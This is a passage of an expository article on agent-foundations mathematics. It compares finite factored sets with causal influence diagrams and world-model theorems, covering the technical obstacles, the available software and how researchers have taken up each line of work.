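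Cycles are harder to convert because the conversion from graphs computes each node's value after its parents' values, and a loop has no first node. If two agents' rules have a single equilibrium, we can treat both rules as functions of the outside settings, which removes the loop. If there are several equilibria, another factor has to select one. For example, if two drivers must keep to the same side of the road, one factor can choose left or right for both, and their rules then have the same history. That shared history may be the right answer for the FairBots. But a set that contains only "both left" and "both right" does not show what one driver would do if the other alone switched sides, which is the response that the discovery algorithms test for.

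Finiteness is a smaller problem. The 2024 theorem on factored spaces covers only finite sets, while a slip probability can be any number from 0 to 1 and Richens and Everitt's theorem uses every possible mixture of interventions. Mayer's extension to real-valued variables removes part of this obstacle. The proofs also share some of their mathematics. Both proofs of the fundamental theorem use polynomials, and Richens and Everitt follow Meek in using polynomial equations to show that exceptions have measure zero.

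Influence diagrams also have better software support. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* mentions PyCID, a program for working with the diagrams, and introduces another package, scikit-agent. No comparable package for factored sets appears to exist as of December 2026.

### Uptake on each side

Researchers outside the original group have continued to develop influence diagrams. The paper that introduces scikit-agent adapts them for economics, with examples about how people divide income between spending and saving. It adds limits on what an agent may choose and a way to join small models into larger ones.

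The theorems about world models have also spread. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats changes in an environment as interventions on a causal model and plans for them. Both it and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cite *Agent Incentives*, Richens and Everitt, and Ceriscioli and Mohan. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves further theorems of this type and cites both the 2024 theorem and its successor. However, a citation is weak evidence that anyone uses the mathematics, and interest in world models does not imply interest in the incentive criteria.

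Some of this interest comes from people close to Garrabrant's field. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* came out of a fellowship in agent foundations, the study of the basic theory of agents. There is much less interest in the other direction. As of December 2026, no later paper appears to build on the 2024 theory of factored spaces, apart from Mayer's own work.

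Unfamiliar mathematics may be part of the reason. In the online discussion of Garrabrant's 2021 talk, one reader said they had thought a good deal about factored sets over a year or two but still went back to Pearl's diagrams and influence diagrams to think about the world. The reader was not sure why, but suspected the combinatorial presentation was a large part of it, and found Christiano's description of the theory as a generalisation of Pearl's easier to follow. Work on causal models can be difficult to read too. Another forum commenter had meant to read Richens and Everitt's paper for some time, but could not get through the formalism and thought the theorem's assumptions fairly limiting.
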